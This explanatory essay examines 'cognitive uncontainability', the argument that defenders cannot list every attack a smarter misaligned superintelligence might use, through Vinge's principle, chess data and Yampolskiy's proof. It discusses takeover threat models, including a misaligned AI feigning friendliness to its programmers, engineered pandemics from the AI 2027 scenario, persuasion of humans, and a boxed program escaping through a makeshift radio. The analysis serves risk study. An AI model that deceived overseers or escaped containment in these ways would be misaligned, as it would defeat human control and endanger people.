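# Can defenders anticipate a smarter adversary? Cognitive uncontainability and its limits

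## The argument and the dispute over it

The term "cognitive uncontainability" comes from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that are good for people. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search its options there, so that it can do things nobody thought of. Containing an agent here means holding its options in one's mind, so an AI on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, may still be cognitively uncontainable if its operators cannot think of everything it might try.

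Some writers on AI risk conclude that a defence that looks complete to its builders may still fail against a much smarter adversary, because the builders cannot list everything the adversary might do and so cannot check that the defence covers it. Critics think this conclusion overestimates what intelligence can do or underestimates how well good defences work.

### The attacker and the defender

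The attacker in the argument is a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. (Arbital's definition requires it to outperform every human on every cognitive problem, but the argument is the same with either definition.) An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it affects.

Such a conflict does not require malice. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons, which he calls orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality means that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI is not automatically kind. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals share many useful intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying out of trouble until victory is nearly certain.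 An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have a use for the atoms in human bodies and a reason to persuade its programmers that it was friendly.

Whether anyone will build a misaligned superintelligence is a separate question. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, finds three open questions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. Uncontainability bears on the second question, so a reader can judge the argument without first deciding how hard alignment is.

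The defenders are governments, firms and communities that rely on widespread protective technology, such as air filters in public buildings, secure software, and programs on people's own phones that warn them of scams. They would have their own AI systems, though perhaps weaker ones than the attacker's. The argument therefore applies to any defender who is less capable than the attacker, even with AI help.

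Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, advocates this kind of defence under the name defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that favour defence and spreading them widely instead of centralising them. In his original 2023 essay, which Nielsen (2023) quotes at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, divides the defensive work into physical, biological, cyber and information defence, and wants safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". One reason is that a central authority strong enough to protect everyone may itself become the danger.

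In July 2025 the dispute turned to a specific scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) went through the AI's possible weapons and described defences against them. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a more powerful AI might win with a strategy the defenders had not thought of.

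### The argument in four steps

Kokotajlo's answer is an instance of a general argument:

1. A less capable agent cannot predict which option a more capable one will choose.
2. In the real world, the less capable agent cannot list the other's options either.
3. People build defences against the attacks they have listed.
4. So their defences probably leave at least one winning attack open.

Step 1 is Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with IBM's chess program, Deep Blue. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves.

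Yudkowsky states step 2 most plainly in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that a powerful AI searches parts of the option space that people do not, and that "we can't foresee all its options". Step 2 includes the words "in the real world" because Arbital makes the claim for rich domains, which are settings too complicated for the weaker party to play perfectly. This excludes tic-tac-toe, where anyone can learn to force a draw. The physical world is a rich domain, and so, according to Arbital, is human psychology, which matters if the attacker's easiest route is to persuade somebody to open a door.

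Step 3 is a claim about how people protect things. Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A bank's threat model might include robbers with guns and cutting tools but leave out robbers who have bribed two managers at once. The bank then builds its vault to stop the robbers it included. Some defences have a list of known threats built into them almost literally. A PCR test detects a virus by amplifying genetic sequences that laboratories already know, so, as Buterin points out, it cannot detect a virus that nobody has yet seen.

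The conclusion in step 4 is that the defences probably leave open a winning attack, meaning one after which people can no longer stop the attacker. For that to be true, at least one of the options missing from the list must be capable of winning, the attacker must be able to find it and carry it out, and the existing defences, though built against other attacks, must not happen to block it. Steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee any of these conditions. Someone who accepts those steps could still think that the unlisted options are mostly variations on listed ones, or mostly useless.

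Defenders have always worked from incomplete lists of possible attacks, and ordinary security manages because they learn from their losses. After thieves start breaking in through skylights, shopkeepers put bars on them. Yudkowsky expects this to fail with AI because people would have to get the important things right on what *AGI Ruin* calls the "first critical try", since a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with spaceflight, where an agency that crashes a lander can try again, though it takes a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The contrast is fair for an attack that succeeds completely, but the survivors of a partly successful attack could add what they learned to their list.

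The size of the attacker's lead also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Buterin described a scenario that would be bad for his own programme. If AI progress came in one great leap, whoever made the leap could use it to find all the other improvements first and then "take over everything". Defenders might miss a few options if their AI is a little weaker than the attacker's, but most of them if the attacker has made such a leap. Steps 1 and 2 as they stand do not distinguish between these cases.

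### Predicting, listing and recognising

The argument is easy to misread because everyday speech runs together three separate abilities.

Predicting means saying which option an opponent will choose, as a waiter can for a customer who has ordered the same lunch for ten years. Listing means writing down all the options, as parents try to do when they move the biscuits to a high shelf and ask how a four-year-old might still get them. Recognising means seeing that an option works once someone shows it, as when a person stuck on a crossword clue hears the answer from a friend and sees at once that it fits.

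Steps 1 and 2 are different claims because either predicting or listing can fail without the other. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* includes an example of prediction failing, though it serves another purpose there. A person watching Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves can list all 20 and give each a probability of 5 per cent, but still have no idea which move is coming. Conversely, a woman may confidently predict that her colleague will take the 5.40 train home, though she could never list all the ways he might get from the office to his house.

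The difference is large for a defender. A town with two gates can guard both without knowing which one the enemy will choose. If defenders had a complete list of attacks and the means to prepare for each one, the attacker's unpredictability would do them little harm. Step 1 alone therefore gives no reason to think defence will fail, and step 2 needs its own support.

Arbital holds that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability because of Vinge's principle. Chess shows that this connection depends on what one is trying to list. A beginner can list the legal moves because the rules fix them, but nobody can usefully list all the plans a strong player might build from those moves. The defender is worse off in the physical world, where no rule book lists even the individual moves.

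An incomplete list does not require a smarter opponent either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches a part of the option space that they find hard to handle. Its strategies could still surprise them because the two sides look in different places. Step 2 is therefore easier to support than step 1 in one respect, since it can hold against opponents that are not superior. For the same reason, an unexpected move is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

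The four steps do not mention whether defenders can recognise a working attack when they see one, but the harm done by an incomplete list depends on this. Defenders who can recognise one can add to their list by hiring former burglars, holding exercises, or asking an AI they trust for suggestions, and then keeping the ideas that would work. Without this ability, they gain much less, because they can only separate the dangerous suggestions from the worthless ones by trying them. Arbital accordingly distinguishes plain uncontainability, in which people fail to imagine an option, from a strong form, in which the agent uses facts they lack, so that they would not realise its plan works even if they saw it in advance.

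In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if people can fully understand an AI's actions in a domain before it carries them out, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. He has in mind plans for the physical world, whose consequences no reader can trace. The rule would be wrong for mathematics, where readers can check a proof they could never have found.

### The two main objections

One objection is that the laws of physics, missing information and the need for experiments limit what any mind can do, and may leave even a superintelligence with no way to win. The other is that good defences do not need a list of possible attacks, because a measure that blocks a whole class of attacks also blocks those in it that nobody has imagined.

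These objections dispute different parts of the argument. A critic who appeals to the limits of the world can accept that nobody will predict a superintelligence or list its options, and dispute only that the unlisted options must include a winning attack. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes this point with the Kobayashi Maru, a *Star Trek* training exercise that the cadet cannot win. Yudkowsky and Soares have considered this objection. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book discusses both the laws of physics and the time an AI would need to develop decisive technology.

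A critic who says that good defences do not need a list denies step 3, at least as a rule that defenders must follow. The PCR test needs the right virus on its list, but an air filter removes particles whatever genetic sequence they carry. Buterin puts much of his hope in measures of this sort. They also rest on assumptions, since a filter does nothing about a poison in the water supply, and a defender has to choose which classes of attack to block. A supporter of the argument can therefore say that defenders still need a list, though a shorter one made up of classes. Buterin's side can reply that a short list of broad classes is far easier to complete than a long list of particular attacks.

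## Why a stronger player's win can be predicted but not its moves

Step 1 of the argument, that a weaker agent cannot predict which option a stronger one will choose, began as a problem in writing fiction. In the 1960s Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and considered a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints his account of why he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

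Vinge later extended the point from characters to forecasts. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology would do and felt "an opaque wall across the future" where superhuman minds came in. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge called what lies beyond that point "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier technological change. This is a much weaker claim than calling it unknowable, and most of what follows concerns the difference.

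Yudkowsky condensed the remark about fiction into Vinge's Law, which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allows that authors can cheat a little. They can choose only puzzles they know the character can solve, plant the means of solving them in an earlier chapter, and decree that a clever-sounding plan works. They can also spend months on a problem that the character solves in seconds, as the novelist Larry Niven observed. A defender who writes scenarios about a superintelligent attacker has the same problem as an author but can't use most of these cheats, because whether a plan works depends on the real world.

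### The imitation proof

Vinge's principle, which is step 1 itself, drops the fiction. The Deep Blue example supports it with a short proof by contradiction.

Suppose that Anna, a club player, could tell exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, without a computer and within the time allowed for a move. In a game against a grandmaster, she could play that move at every turn and expect the same results as Deep Blue. That would make her as strong as Deep Blue. But she is a weaker player, so she cannot have this ability.

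The proof works because skill at chess consists entirely of choosing moves, which anyone can then carry out. In football, by contrast, a supporter may know exactly where a striker will put a free kick but be unable to put one there himself, so he can predict the kick perfectly without being as good as the striker. The principle therefore applies to an attacker whose advantage lies in choosing better, but not to one whose advantage lies in having more factories or soldiers. Knowing which road the tanks will take, for example, may do little to help a village.

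### How much of a game a weaker player can predict

The proof rules out only perfect prediction. Many chess moves are easy to guess, such as taking back a piece that the opponent has just captured. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the choices of chess engines with the moves people had made in the same positions. A strong version of the engine Leela matched the human move 40 per cent of the time. Someone who guessed that Leela would play the move they would choose themselves would have been right about that often, at least in positions like those in human games.

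Human players match a stronger program's moves less often in harder positions, though study can raise the rate again. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) chose positions illustrating ideas they had extracted from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing against itself. They asked four of the world's best grandmasters for the best continuation and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters scored 0, 33, 25 and 38 per cent. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they scored 42, 58, 42 and 44 per cent on new positions based on the same ideas. Each score comes from only 12 to 16 positions, so the last grandmaster's gain is a single puzzle, and the second set may have been easier. Still, all four improved, which suggests that part of the gap came from unfamiliarity and that examples can close some of it.

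Predicting a whole game is much harder than predicting a single move, because errors accumulate. If a forecaster has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of a strong player's moves right, independently of the others, her chance of getting 40 in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. For an even chance, she would need to be right more than 98 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because real errors cluster in complicated games. Although she almost never predicts a whole game, she misses only four of the 40 moves on average.

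How much the four misses cost her depends on where they fall. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied cheating in chess by letting two copies of the engine Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, roughly that of a player who is past the beginner stage. A full-strength Stockfish, rated 3190 and stronger than any human, could choose a few of White's moves. Keren averaged the results over a million games for each method, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

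| Help given to White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.59 |
| One well-timed move | 0.71 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.82 |

For the well-timed moves, the helper stepped in when the expected gain from doing so was high relative to the expected gain from waiting. Human players waste more of their advantages, and Keren estimates that their scores would be about 0.08 lower.

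In these games, the imitation proof applies by degrees. Foreseeing the stronger player's move in five ordinary positions would hardly improve a weaker player's results, but foreseeing it at one turning point would help her a good deal. Since she remains weaker, the moves she fails to foresee must include enough of the ones that matter. A high average rate of prediction should therefore give a defender little reassurance, because an attacker may do nine obvious things and win with a tenth that the defender did not foresee.

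### Why the result is easier to predict

An opponent can be hard to predict without being strong. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents a program built to imitate human players, and even that program predicts only about 56 per cent of their moves, though these players are much weaker than the best engines. A player who chose moves at random would be even harder to predict but easy to beat.

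Arbital makes this comparison more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to play badly.

Some arithmetic helps explain how both expectations can be right. Suppose that at each turn she gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that lose the game, because she cannot see that they lose. RandomBlue chooses its moves according to her probabilities, so it will play a losing move on average one turn in twenty, and its chance of getting through 40 turns without one is 0.95^40, about 13 per cent. Deep Blue plays none of these moves if it searches far enough ahead to find out that they lose.

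She should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks poor to her, she should suspect that it is better than she thought, since the program chose it over the one she expected. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should still think it poor and expect to win sooner. Arbital calls her state of mind in the first case Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a stronger agent's actions while being confident of the result it will reach.

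Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to a strange city who gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor cannot guess which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he confidently expects to arrive. One reader replied in the comments that every control system behaves like this. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. The reader is right, and the example removes some of the mystery. When varying steps lead to a steady result, that is evidence that something is steering towards it, whether a world champion or a thermostat.

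Predicting the result requires knowing both the agent's goal and whether it can overcome the obstacles in its way. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C only if the boiler is powerful enough for the weather, and the friend reaches the airport only if the roads are open.

In chess the second condition has a number attached. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

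E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

For equal players, d is 0 and E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(-d/400) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the weaker player can expect about nine points over a hundred games. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(-d/400) is 0.01, so E is about 0.99, and the weaker player can expect about one point. An expected score of 0.91 need not mean 91 wins in a hundred games, since 82 wins and 18 draws give the same total. The calculation uses only the difference in ratings, so someone who does not know the rules of chess could do it.

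The formula can also convert game results into a rating difference. After subtracting White's usual advantage, the one well-timed move in Keren's games was worth about 140 rating points and the two well-timed moves about 255, while the five random moves together were worth about 50.

A small lead gives little basis for predicting the winner. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, as 3.5–2.5, which by the formula corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. A beginner could be sure of losing to Deep Blue, but nobody had good grounds for being sure that Kasparov would lose. Vinge's principle still applies when the lead is small, because the imitation proof works for any difference in strength.

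Someone can accept the principle without expecting a superintelligent attacker to win. Ratings come from games already played, and there is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Confidence can come instead from knowing how a system is designed. Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers did not know its moves but, because they knew how it searched, had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so. Defenders might learn a misaligned AI's goals and how well it plans from such knowledge, but not whether its starting position is good enough to win. Elo ratings compare players who begin with equal forces, and a grandmaster who gives up the queen before the first move can lose to a far weaker opponent.

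### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the imitation proof from chess to everything a superintelligence might do. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even when they know its ultimate goals. The proof runs as follows:

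1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Then the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The inference from 1 to 2 is safe in chess, where both players face the same board and anyone can carry out any move. Elsewhere it is doubtful. A superintelligence decides using its own information and equipment, and a person who predicts its decisions may be unable to carry them out, like the football supporter. Predicting those decisions also doesn't tell her what the superintelligence would do about her own problems, which she would need to know to match its performance on them.

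The step from 2 to 3 assumes that making the same decisions proves the same intelligence. A spy who has photographed the enemy's plan of attack can predict the attack without becoming a better general. Yampolskiy could answer that the photograph covers only one plan, whereas his definition requires consistent prediction. That answer keeps the proof valid, but the conclusion is narrower than it first seemed, since a defender may need to predict only the next attack.

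The narrower reading matches the title of the published version. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists it as a paper on the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", which means that a person will fail to predict at least one action. Yampolskiy accepts this reading when he writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that we could use economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, and that we would know a good deal about the world they would make if we knew their values. Bostrom's examples concern results, which people can predict under Vingean uncertainty, so they do not conflict with the proof.

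Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. The Leela comparison fits this rule poorly, because the engine matched the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 equally often, although the weakest group was 800 points further below it than the strongest. Players' own moves are only a rough guide to what they would predict an engine to play, but if the rule held, the engine should have matched the stronger players at least slightly more often.

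He also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion does not follow from his proof, though perfect safety may well be impossible for other reasons. Arbital remarks that a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice is safe because of the limits on what the program can do, so he does not need to predict its moves. The proof does not address whether anyone can set such limits for a superintelligence acting in the physical world.

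### Time limits

A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's principle objected that a person with enough paper could work out Deep Blue's exact move by doing all the program's calculations by hand. The reader was not convinced that Deep Blue or AlphaGo, the Go program, is more intelligent than people if "more intelligent" means more than "faster". He argued that if they do count as more intelligent, the principle applies to them only under time constraints.

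The principle that a weaker player can't predict a stronger player's moves has to include the condition that the predictor has no more time than the stronger player and no machine to help her. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Someone who worked through its program by hand at one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. She would then have the right move, and could play as well as Deep Blue if her opponent were willing to wait. The imitation proof still holds, because a person with a copy of the program and unlimited time is no longer the weaker player. A second computer running the same program would give her Deep Blue's move in three minutes, provided it did exactly the same calculations.

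Without a copy of the stronger agent's program, how much extra time helps a defender depends on where the agent's advantage comes from. Vinge separated minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are better in some deeper way. His example of the first is a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does, which gives him years of his own time to devise advice that will set him free. In principle, the guards could follow his reasoning given enough time. For the second, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The comparison may be unfair to people, who, unlike dogs, can write down a method they don't understand and follow it line by line. But somebody has to give them the method, and an attacker has no reason to.

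The principle that a stronger player's moves can't be predicted assumes limited time. Defenders in an emergency usually face that limit, so the condition barely weakens the principle in the cases where the argument uses it. It matters more before an attack, when people may have months to study a system, run copies of it and learn from its past choices, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's.

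### Choices and options

Yampolskiy gives "Cognitive Uncontainability" as another name for his result, but his proof covers only step 1 of the argument, not step 2. Schut and colleagues observed that grandmasters could list a stronger player's move without predicting it. In the final round of their study, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another.

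The imitation proof would work the same way whether or not Anna had a list of every move open to Deep Blue.

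## Options we fail to imagine and options we could not recognise

Step 2 of the argument, that the weaker agent cannot list the stronger one's options, has a weak and a strong version. In weak uncontainability, people would recognise the missing option if someone showed it to them. In strong uncontainability, they would not recognise it even then, because they lack the facts it depends on.

Arbital illustrates both cases with someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He might never think of running river water over the surfaces near his rooms, but he would see that it could work as soon as a neighbour suggested it. He would not recognise an air conditioner as a solution, even from an accurate sketch.

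### What the householder would need to know

An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a loop of pipe that runs partly indoors and partly outdoors. Indoors, the fluid is at low pressure, so it boils at perhaps 5°C and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside. Outdoors, the vapour gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. A narrow valve then lowers the pressure before the liquid returns indoors.

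The householder might know that evaporation cools things, since people had long kept water cool in porous jars. But he would not know that squeezing a gas heats it, or that a liquid boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure. Without those facts, he would have no reason to expect cold air from the machine. He would not even expect it to run unless he knew that electricity can drive a compressor.

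If somebody switched the air conditioner on, he would feel the cold air and change his mind. Strong uncontainability is therefore a failure to recognise a solution before seeing it work. Defenders can't safely test an attack this way, because running it could cause the harm they are trying to prevent.

*AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, uses a looser idea of a missing fact. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI has a world-changing plan that people could not have made, it knows at least one thing they did not, which is that those actions lead to that result. By this standard, the answer to a crossword clue someone cannot solve is also a missing fact. Strong uncontainability requires that people still lack the fact after seeing the plan.

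A teacher could explain the air conditioner to the householder, but not to a chimpanzee. Some ideas may be beyond people in the same way, and Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues that some probably are. He reasons that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors few abilities beyond those they needed to survive. He also argues that every other species lacks some of the abilities needed to understand nature fully, so ours probably does too. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if n cases have all turned out the same way, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a billion species, that is almost 1.

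Wolpert himself calls this argument crude. The same rule, applied to humans just before they developed science, would have implied that they had almost no chance of doing so. His conclusion also concerns a complete account of physical reality, which an attack on a power station probably would not require.

### From tic-tac-toe to the real world

Whether an agent is containable depends on the observer and the domain. An adult can hold the whole of tic-tac-toe in mind, but a five-year-old cannot. A superintelligence might be fully containable at tic-tac-toe and strongly uncontainable at persuading people.

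*Rich domain*, another of Yudkowsky's pages, ranks domains by richness. Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go with fixed rules are at the bottom, followed by tic-tac-toe as people actually play it, the human brain, the Internet and finally the real world. A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it has too many good strategies for people to search them all and that what people know about it does not easily let them rule out an event or conclude that an agent cannot achieve a goal.

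Chess with fixed rules meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all the good plans, but we can still prove that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky therefore does not count chess as rich, describing it as a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. A weak player there may not see why a move is good, but she has every fact she needs to work it out.

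Some problems are hard but not rich, in that thinking harder doesn't help. Arbital describes such a problem as a landscape with one inaccessible peak on an otherwise flat plain. A combination lock is close to this if wrong guesses give no hint about the right number, because a genius with ten guesses then has the same chance as anyone else. Many real locks do give hints, such as small differences in how the dial feels.

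A closed game becomes open when a player can act outside the board and will do whatever brings about the result. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists less exotic ways to win a real game of chess, such as bribing the referees or moving the pieces while the opponent looks away. Arbital's *Real-world domain* gives an example from ordinary work, in which a robot driver runs a hedge fund and pays a human to drive the car.

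*Rich domain* mentions a precedent for the radio. Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, to produce a circuit with a regular beat. The algorithm contained no concept of a radio, but it arrived at a circuit that worked as one and picked up a beat from nearby computers.

A physical connection does not always give an agent a usable option. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but according to Arbital, even an AI probably could not use this to control anything there. Whether a real game is meaningfully open therefore depends on what the player can reach and control. For any superintelligence that can do more than report what follows from the standard axioms of set theory, Arbital recommends assuming at least a one-in-three chance that it is uncontainable. Arbital does not derive this figure, so it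 is best read as advice not to assume that a restricted system is safe.

### Searching where people do not look

Physics has examples of programs that surprise people in this way without being more capable than them overall. Krenn and Champion (2026) report that their programs have discovered experimental setups "that no human physicists could find", including ways to generate complex quantum entanglement. Researchers at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory in the United States, used AI to look for more sensitive designs. A researcher quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025) called the first results "really not comprehensible by people" and complained that the designs had no sense of symmetry or beauty. His team later cleaned them up and found ideas that people could interpret. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They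 Work* adds that the humans were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

These designs are examples of weak uncontainability, even though they may sound like air conditioners shown to people in the 11th century. The physicists knew the laws that the designs relied on, so they could calculate whether a design would work before they understood why.

Scientific American reports that Krenn's group needed days or even weeks to understand what an earlier program, MELVIN, had found, though they could then generalise the solution immediately. They could follow the results of a later program, THESEUS, almost at once. Its designers wanted people to understand its output, but an attacker would not want defenders to understand its plan. A defender who needs two weeks to understand a plan is no better off during a two-day attack than one who could never understand it.

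### Four arguments about strong uncontainability

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that rich domains probably have rules nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky's main example is human psychology. In *AGI Ruin* he cites optical illusions, hypnosis and mania as signs of how little people understand the brain. He expects a superintelligence to beat people in this domain by "magic", meaning that they would not understand why its strategy worked even if they saw it.

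Illusions show that the brain has features nobody would have guessed. They are much weaker evidence that some undiscovered feature would let a speaker control a listener, since misjudging the length of two lines does not make someone do what another person wants. Con artists and spies have succeeded with bribery, blackmail, flattery and lies, which anyone can understand. An attacker could use these methods too, and a defender who lost to them would have had all the facts needed to see the danger.

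People in the 10th century could not have set a limit on the technology of the 20th, although their brains were like ours, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. This is a good reason for modesty, but the 10th century had very few precise, tested laws, while physicists today can predict some quantities to better than one part in a billion. The theories that replaced Newton's changed the predictions mostly for extreme conditions, such as speeds close to that of light, and engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges. A surprise that mattered in an ordinary city would be more likely to come from biology or software, where people may know the basic rules but not everything that follows from them.

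Some domains, though, are understood well enough that people can set firm limits on any agent. No chemical reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79. But this rules out only one way to get gold. Someone who wants it can still buy it, steal it or make a few atoms of it in a particle accelerator. Defenders usually care whether an adversary reaches its goal, so they need to rule out the other methods as well.

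The Fermi paradox provides a weaker limit. It is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when the galaxy is old enough for some to have spread across it. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, aliens could reach Earth from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is some evidence that even very advanced minds never find such physics. It is almost no help to a defender in anticipating attacks on Earth, because a new way to make a virus spread would leave no trace visible from another star.

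### Ball's objection to the comparison of centuries

In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, attacked this comparison in March 2026 in a piece titled *2023*. He asks readers to imagine a baby, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1000. Ball doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because intelligence is not the same as knowledge. Ball writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him but would do worse on a biology test. In his view, most interesting facts about the world do not follow from first principles, so people have to find them by experiment, and some processes cannot be predicted faster than they happen.

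Ball is right about the comparison. The 21st century would win because of knowledge and industry that many people built up over a thousand years, and its babies are no cleverer than those of the 11th. The comparison shows how much a lead in knowledge matters, but not how quickly a more intelligent mind could gain one. The TIME article also compares humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish and to *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. Ball's example of the child answers these comparisons less well, because in both cases one side is better at thinking. But chess is a closed game, and *Homo sapiens* also took a very long time to accumulate its technology.

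*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026) gives the best reply to Ball. It accepts his conclusion about the child in ancient Greece but points out that an AI would begin with much of humanity's recorded knowledge. Some important discoveries came from connecting facts already known in different fields. Darwin's theory of natural selection took shape after he read Malthus on population, and Larry Page, a founder of Google, ranked web pages by treating links like academic citations. An AI with that knowledge could look for such connections systematically.

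The same response estimates how much work an AI could do. Ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 days of work in one day, or about 274 years' worth. But each copy would have only ten days to think, so the total overstates their progress on any problem where each step depends on the one before. The scenario also assumes that the rest of the world stands still while the copies work, so they have only old data and no new experiments.

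In his essay, Ball also argues that much knowledge is not on record, which is an answer to the point about recorded knowledge. His example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose staff collectively know how to do things that no employee could do alone or write down.

Weak uncontainability is very plausible for an AI that starts with the world's libraries, because it could combine published facts into a plan that nobody had thought of. Reviewers could look up the same facts, though. When the biologist T. H. Huxley first understood natural selection, he thought how stupid he had been not to think of it himself. To gain an advantage like that of the air conditioner, an AI would have to work out or discover by experiment facts that are in no library.

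A superintelligence might not need to be as far beyond us as we are beyond the 11th century to win. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, another reply to Ball, argues that an AI only has to be better than people, and that nobody needs to deduce relativity from a falling apple to make a biological weapon. Ball's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have so large an advantage, but it does little to show that defenders could list its attacks.

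### Reviewing a plan

Under weak uncontainability, how much defenders gain from reviewing proposed plans depends on how much easier it is to check a plan than to invent one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks checking is generally easy. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), strongly disagrees. He expects that most things in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he missed when he bought them because he did not know what to look for.

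One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows indoor air out through the hose, so warm air from outside comes in through gaps in the building to replace it. Buyers could look up all the physics, but many never think to ask where the replacement air comes from. Reviewers can therefore miss a fault even when they have all the scientific facts they need.

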